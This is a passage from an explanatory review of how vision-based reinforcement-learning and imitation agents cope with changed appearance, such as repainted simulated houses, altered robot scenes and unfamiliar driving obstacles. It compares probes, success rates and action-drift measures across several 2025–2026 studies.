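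In the first layer of the same network, a probe on all the activations identified the current target only 20 per cent of the time, yet several single channels detected blue or red keys with over 90 per cent accuracy. These tests differ, since detecting a key isn't the same as identifying it as the next target. But the whole-layer probe's inputs included those channels, so its poor score doesn't mean that the layer lacked information about the keys. The probe may have had too many inputs for the number of examples.

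A researcher could apply this kind of test to an obstacle's colour by first finding the direction in the code that a probe uses to distinguish black discs from grey ones. They would then change only the code's component along that direction, setting it to the value it has when the disc is the other colour. This keeps the code close to its normal range. If the change alters the predicted movement or the chosen route, and an equally long shift in a random direction does not, the agent uses the colour.

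The table gives an example of each combination of whether a feature can be decoded and whether the agent uses it. The last example needs no probe because Subedi and colleagues coloured the furniture, except for the goal object, at random and gave the expert no information about colour.

| Can a probe read the feature? | Does the agent use it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The maze agent's current target. A probe reads it with 97.6% accuracy, and shifting the same layer changes which key the agent goes to. |
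| Yes | No | The random letter c. A probe detects it with 90.3% accuracy, but it never changes the network's answers. |
| Not with a linear probe | Very probably | The positions of the goal and obstacles in the learned code of Subedi and colleagues. R² is near 0, but the robot reaches 80.5% of its goals in an unfamiliar room. |
| No | No | The random colours of the furniture, in the code of the expert that receives only positions and motion. |

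## Agents tested in repainted houses

Probing or editing a code requires access to the agent's network, but anyone with a suitable simulator can repaint the walls and run the agent again. If the agent found its goal before the repainting but fails afterwards, with every wall, door and object still in the same place, its behaviour depends on the house's appearance. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) ran this test on 200 agents, changing different parts of a house's appearance separately and together.

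### One house, one look

The agent has to find an object, such as a bed, in a house from ProcTHOR, a collection of computer-generated homes. At each step it receives a colour image and then moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 30 degrees left or right, or tilts its camera 30 degrees up or down. It succeeds if, within 200 steps, it comes within 1.5 metres of the object and has it in view. The reward, which does not depend on colour, is 10 for success, plus 1 for each metre by which the agent reduces its straight-line distance to the object, minus 0.01 for each step.

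Srivastava and colleagues chose five houses with 128 to 681 reachable floor positions each. The goal is a bed in three houses, a fridge in one and a television in one, and its position is fixed. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps in one house with one appearance. In each house, the researchers kept a fifth of the floor positions out of training and drew 25 starting poses (a position and a heading) from them, which they used for every test in that house. They trained eight types of agent in each house with five random seeds, for a total of 200 agents.

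For each house, the researchers built copies that each changed one thing: the materials of the walls, floors and ceilings, the lighting, the sky outside, the goal object, the other objects, or the clutter. Each replacement object was a different model of the same type, such as another fridge. The clutter consisted of two to eight small objects on existing surfaces. Further copies combined several changes.

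They loaded each of these copies in the simulator three times. Each time they checked that the agent could reach exactly the same floor positions as in the original and all 25 starting poses, and that the number of goal objects was the same. New surfaces, lighting, sky and clutter left the length of every route to the goal unchanged. Swapping an object, such as a fridge, for another slightly changes its shape as well as its appearance. The researchers swapped the goal only if they had a replacement with the same footprint, which ruled out one house. Even so, the swap changed the distance to the goal's surface by up to 0.49 metres.

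### Which changes make agents fail

The table gives the success rates after each single change, averaged over the eight agent types and for PPO alone. PPO is a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, and here the reward also trained its encoder.

| What changed | Average of eight types | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Clutter | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Lighting | 0.92 | 0.93 |
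| Other objects | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Sky | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Goal object (four houses) | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 0.66 | 0.59 |

On average, repainting lowered success by far the most, but the effect varied between houses. In one house, average success fell from 0.96 to 0.87, and in another from 0.90 to 0.32. Each house has only one repainted version, so the difference could come from the house or from the new materials. The overall result doesn't depend on any single house, though. If any one house is left out, repainting still lowers success by 0.21 to 0.33, and no other single change lowers it by more than 0.10.

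The other types of agent differ from PPO in their encoder, their learning algorithm or both. One is PPO trained on images whose colours vary at random. Three use PPO with a frozen encoder (I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2) that other researchers had trained on large image collections. Another is DreamerV3, which learns a world model by reconstructing images. TD-MPC2 also learns a world model, but it predicts codes, rewards and values instead. The last type is TD-MPC2 with DINOv2's frozen output as its input in place of images.

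| Agent | Nothing changed | New surfaces | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO with colour variation | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PPO with I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| PPO with MAE | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Five of DreamerV3's 25 runs never learned the original house. The first two columns leave them out, but the last includes them.

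DINOv2's features made agents much less sensitive to changes in lighting, sky and objects, each of which lowered success by at most 5 points with PPO and 2 points with TD-MPC2. Repainting the surfaces still lowered the success of TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 from 0.99 to 0.87 in one house and from 1.00 to 0.70 in another, though by at most 4 points in the other three. The agents with MAE and I-JEPA did even worse on new surfaces than plain PPO, so freezing a pretrained encoder isn't enough by itself. The two DINOv2 agents also differ in their learning algorithm and in how many parameters they train, so the results don't show that planning with a world model makes an agent more robust.

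With everything but the clutter changed, DreamerV3 kept a larger share of its original success than TD-MPC2 did, by 11 points, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.17). The study therefore doesn't support the idea that having to reconstruct the walls makes DreamerV3 depend more on paint than TD-MPC2 does.

PPO's failure with a new goal object is a different problem, because the agent can ignore the wall's paint but has to recognise the goal. A good code should therefore record that an object is a fridge, but not which fridge it is. PPO was trained with only one fridge, and recognising that fridge's door or handle would have earned it the same reward as recognising fridges in general. With a different fridge, its success rate fell from 94 to 33 per cent. TD-MPC2 still succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the new fridge, so the slightly different shape had not made the task much harder.

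### Why image difference is a poor guide

A simpler explanation would be that agents fail in proportion to how much the image changes. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues pooled the pixels from the 25 starting views and measured how far the distribution of colours had moved, in grey levels from 0 to 255. The distance is 5 if every pixel gets 5 levels brighter, but 0 if two equally large walls swap colours, because the number of pixels of each colour stays the same.

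Across all 69 changed houses, the rank correlation between this distance and the average drop in success was 0.73. Most of that correlation comes from the repaints, which produced most of the largest colour shifts and the largest drops. The correlation was 0.37 among changes that left the surfaces alone and 0.11 among repaints.

The measure can be misleading, as it was in one of the houses with a bed. Replacing the bed changed the colours by 1 level and lowered PPO's result by 41 points, while repainting changed them by 71 levels and lowered it by 14 points. The bed fills few pixels, but the agent needs those pixels to recognise its goal.

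The kind of change affects success, as well as where the change is made. New lighting and a new sky shifted the colours by about the same amount on average, 5.6 and 5.4 levels, but PPO's success was 0.93 with the new lighting and 0.75 with the new sky. The new lighting acted like a change of brightness, while the new sky also altered the colour balance indoors. In the house with the fridge, the new sky shifted red by 17.5 levels but blue by only 2.9.

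Comparing each pixel with the one at the same place in the original view works better, with a correlation of 0.86 overall and 0.62 without repaints. It still doesn't distinguish between changed pixels that belong to the goal, to a wall the agent steers by, and to clutter.

### Why the separate effects don't add up

For PPO, the drops in success rate from the five separate changes in the full version (surfaces, lighting, sky, all objects, and clutter) add up to 0.94, which would leave it with no successes. Changing everything together lowered its success rate by 0.64, so it still found the goal in about three episodes out of ten.

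Part of the reason is that an agent can't fail the same episode twice. If each change independently turned a fixed share of the remaining successes into failures, we would multiply the shares that survive each change instead of adding the drops. This gives a predicted success rate of about 0.27 for PPO, close to the measured 0.29.

The same calculation fails for TD-MPC2. Its separate drops add up to 0.34, and multiplying the shares predicts a success rate of about 0.68, but the joint change lowered success by 0.45, to 0.54. The changes seem to worsen each other's effects. Perhaps the agent can find its way by either the walls or the furniture, as long as one of them is unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

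The apparent effect of a change therefore depends on what else has already changed. Repainting lowered PPO's performance by 35 points in an otherwise unchanged house, but by 15 points in one that already had new clutter, lighting, sky and objects.

### From behaviour back to the code

The PPO policy receives information about the house only through the encoder's code. If repainting the house makes the agent reliably fail from a pose where it used to succeed, the repaint must have changed the code as well as the actions.

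However, the code might not contain the wall's colour as a feature that a probe could read. The encoder may instead turn an unfamiliar wall or floor texture into values that in training corresponded to a doorway or a nearby obstacle. Success rates can't distinguish this error from a code that contains the colour.

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a policy can misread changes in appearance. The researchers trained an agent in a simple game in which it runs to the right past obstacles, and kept the game's look constant. They then froze the encoder, held the state of the game fixed, and varied the background, the agent's own appearance, or the number of lookalike characters, so any variation in the encoder's output had to come from the look. Most of it lay along directions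 in which the output had already varied during training. Because the look was constant during training, those directions carried information such as the agent's position and the layout. The policy could therefore respond to a new background as if the agent's position had changed.

Zelezetsky and colleagues also report that the ten leading directions contain 85 to 96 per cent of the squared shift in the average code. That figure is harder to interpret because the training codes come from many positions and the test codes from a fixed state, so the averages would differ even if the appearance hadn't changed. The researchers also didn't repaint the obstacles.

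Their remedy adds random noise along the leading directions during training so that the policy learns to tolerate such shifts. This raised the peak average return in the game by up to 20 per cent. They say they aren't trying to make the encoder invariant. An agent can evidently become more robust to a new look by learning to tolerate the changes in its encoder's output.

This is one reason unchanged success doesn't show that a code leaves appearance out. Another is that success is a coarse measure. A route of 6 metres takes 24 forward moves and some turns, and the agent has 200 steps, so it can wander a lot and still arrive. Srivastava and colleagues report only success rates, not path lengths. Clutter left average success at 0.94, but it could have changed the codes, and even the routes, without changing that figure. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest next comparing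 the codes at the same poses across houses.

### Comparing predicted actions

A measure between the code and the final result is the action that the policy predicts. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, used it to audit simulated robot arms that had learned by imitation. One task was to pass a cube from one arm to another, and the other was to stack two cubes. The researchers rendered the same moment of a demonstration twice, once normally and once with an altered look, and gave both images to the policy. They call the difference between its two answers the action drift:

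d = average over time steps of ‖N(a′) − N(a)‖.

Here a is the action predicted from the normal image and a′ is the action predicted from the altered one. N puts the components of an action on a common scale, so that a joint with a large range doesn't dominate. If the rescaled action changes from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1), the drift at that step is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The drift measures sensitivity to appearance rather than error, so both actions may be wrong.

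D'urso and colleagues tested 22 altered conditions, with new table and background colours, shadows, irrelevant objects, a cloth under the cubes, and combinations of these. Average success fell from 0.96 to 0.30 in the passing task and from 0.90 to 0.32 in the stacking task. Conditions with larger drift had higher failure rates (rank correlation 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking). The audit, which did not require running the robot in any of these conditions, predicted which ones would cause more failures.

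The audit would suit the repainted houses well because it could register changes in the agent's action probabilities that leave the success rate the same. A PPO agent assigns a probability to each of its five actions. At a given pose, it might move forward with a probability of 0.90 in the original house and 0.55 after a repaint. Forward would still be the most likely action, and the agent might still reach its goal.

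The measure has limits, several of which D'urso and colleagues list. A large drift may be harmless if the policy has switched to another valid way of doing the task, and a small drift may grow into a failure as the robot acts on it over many steps. Policies that choose actions at random need many samples per image. A drift of zero also doesn't show whether the code changed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar looks

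Srivastava and colleagues trained each agent in one house with one set of materials, so nothing in the training indicated that paint was irrelevant. Scholz and colleagues, by contrast, trained their vehicle with both kinds of obstacle.

Within a single house, paint can also provide landmarks, since an agent can use the kitchen tiles to choose which way to turn. Repainting removes these landmarks along with the irrelevant detail. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the surface effect may reflect both losses, so not all of the drop from 0.94 to 0.66 is evidence of a badly chosen code. An encoder that had discarded the paint might have done worse in the original house. One could reduce this problem by training the agent in the same house with many paint jobs, so that no colour marks a particular room, and then testing it with a new paint job.

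Variation in training seems to help most with similar changes at test time. The PPO agent with colour variation trained on images with random shifts in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Its success under a new sky, which alters the colour balance, was 0.87, compared with 0.75 for plain PPO. Both agents scored 0.59 with new surfaces, perhaps because shifting an image's colours doesn't create new textures.

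*Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot arm whose encoder is designed to keep independent features in separate parts of its representation. The arm coped with distracting backgrounds, but its performance collapsed almost completely when the table's colour changed. The researchers suspect that the encoder can't separate the colours of the table and the object if the two never vary independently in training. Randomising the table's colour during training reduced the problem.

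D'urso and colleagues measured how well such training carries over to new visual conditions. They trained the cube-passing policy further on 20 altered examples, chosen because they had changed its actions in different ways. Its success rate across the 22 conditions rose from 0.30 to 0.96. In conditions with new colours, shadow angles and distractor shapes, its success rate was only 0.57, compared with 0.02 for the original policy. Training on 500 randomly chosen examples brought the success rate in the new conditions to 0.90.

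### Obstacles with a new look

Few tests change only an obstacle's appearance. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes close with pairs of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar. The paper focuses on the four learned driving models that did well on the ordinary routes.

One test used stop signs covered with stickers, snow and other textures. Three of the four models were unaffected. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stopping offences in 33 per cent of cases, up from 6 per cent. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line.

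Unfamiliar obstacles in the lane were much harder. The models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 on a combined measure of driving quality and success. These obstacles also had new shapes and arrangements, so appearance alone may not explain the failures.

One test put a wall across the road. In four cases out of five, the wall carried a full-size picture of a road, and in the fifth it was plain brick. All four models scored 0, down from around 100 on a comparison route with no wall. Some models steered as if the painted road were real, but the drop in score doesn't isolate the effect of the picture, because the models failed at the plain brick wall too. Measuring that effect would require models that can stop for a brick wall.

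A test with simulated drones controls the layout more strictly. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) flew each agent through the same 30 obstacle courses twice, once with bare surfaces and once with floor markings, wall panels and bands of windows. The lighting also changed. An agent with exact depth images completed 30 courses with bare surfaces and 29 with patterned ones. Another agent, trained without wall patterns, used an event camera, which records changes in brightness and so responds to patterns as well as edges. It completed 25 courses with bare surfaces and 21 with patterned ones.

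Ou and colleagues plausibly attribute the second drop to the patterns, but a difference of four courses is weak evidence. Even if the outcome changed on only those four, a sign test would give p = 0.125. A third agent, trained on fully rendered scenes, completed four more courses with the patterns than without them.

Lighting changes did almost no harm in the five houses, but they can matter a great deal elsewhere. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) tested agents that follow written instructions through buildings. The success rate of NaVid, which uses only colour images, fell from 22.4 to 10.0 per cent under dimmer panel lighting in unfamiliar buildings. The success rate of an agent that also used depth fell only from 18.8 to 17.4 per cent. The two agents differ in other ways too, so depth may not fully explain the result.

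*Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025) examines both the robot's driving and its encoder's codes. A wheeled robot that had learned to follow tracks marked by cones could also follow tracks marked by other objects. The researchers then encoded more than 36,000 synthetic images, using codes of different sizes. At some sizes, the distribution of codes clearly differed between markers, so whether the encoder ignored the type of marker depended partly on how many numbers each code contained. The markers differed in shape as well as colour.

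An agent can score well on all these tests by not reacting, so they need a counterpart in which it should react. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) includes both kinds of test for robots that follow instructions. Some edits to the scene or the instruction preserve the task, so the robot's actions should stay largely the same. Others change the task, for example by swapping the target object or the destination, and should change the actions. For these, the study measures how often the robot still completes the old task, and a lower rate counts as better. A robot that stopped working altogether would also score well, so it also matters whether the robot completes the new task.

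The counterpart in the houses would be to move the bed to another room without changing the paint. The agents' success from unfamiliar starting poses suggests that they use what they see, but it does not show whether they are looking for the bed or heading for the place where it has always been.
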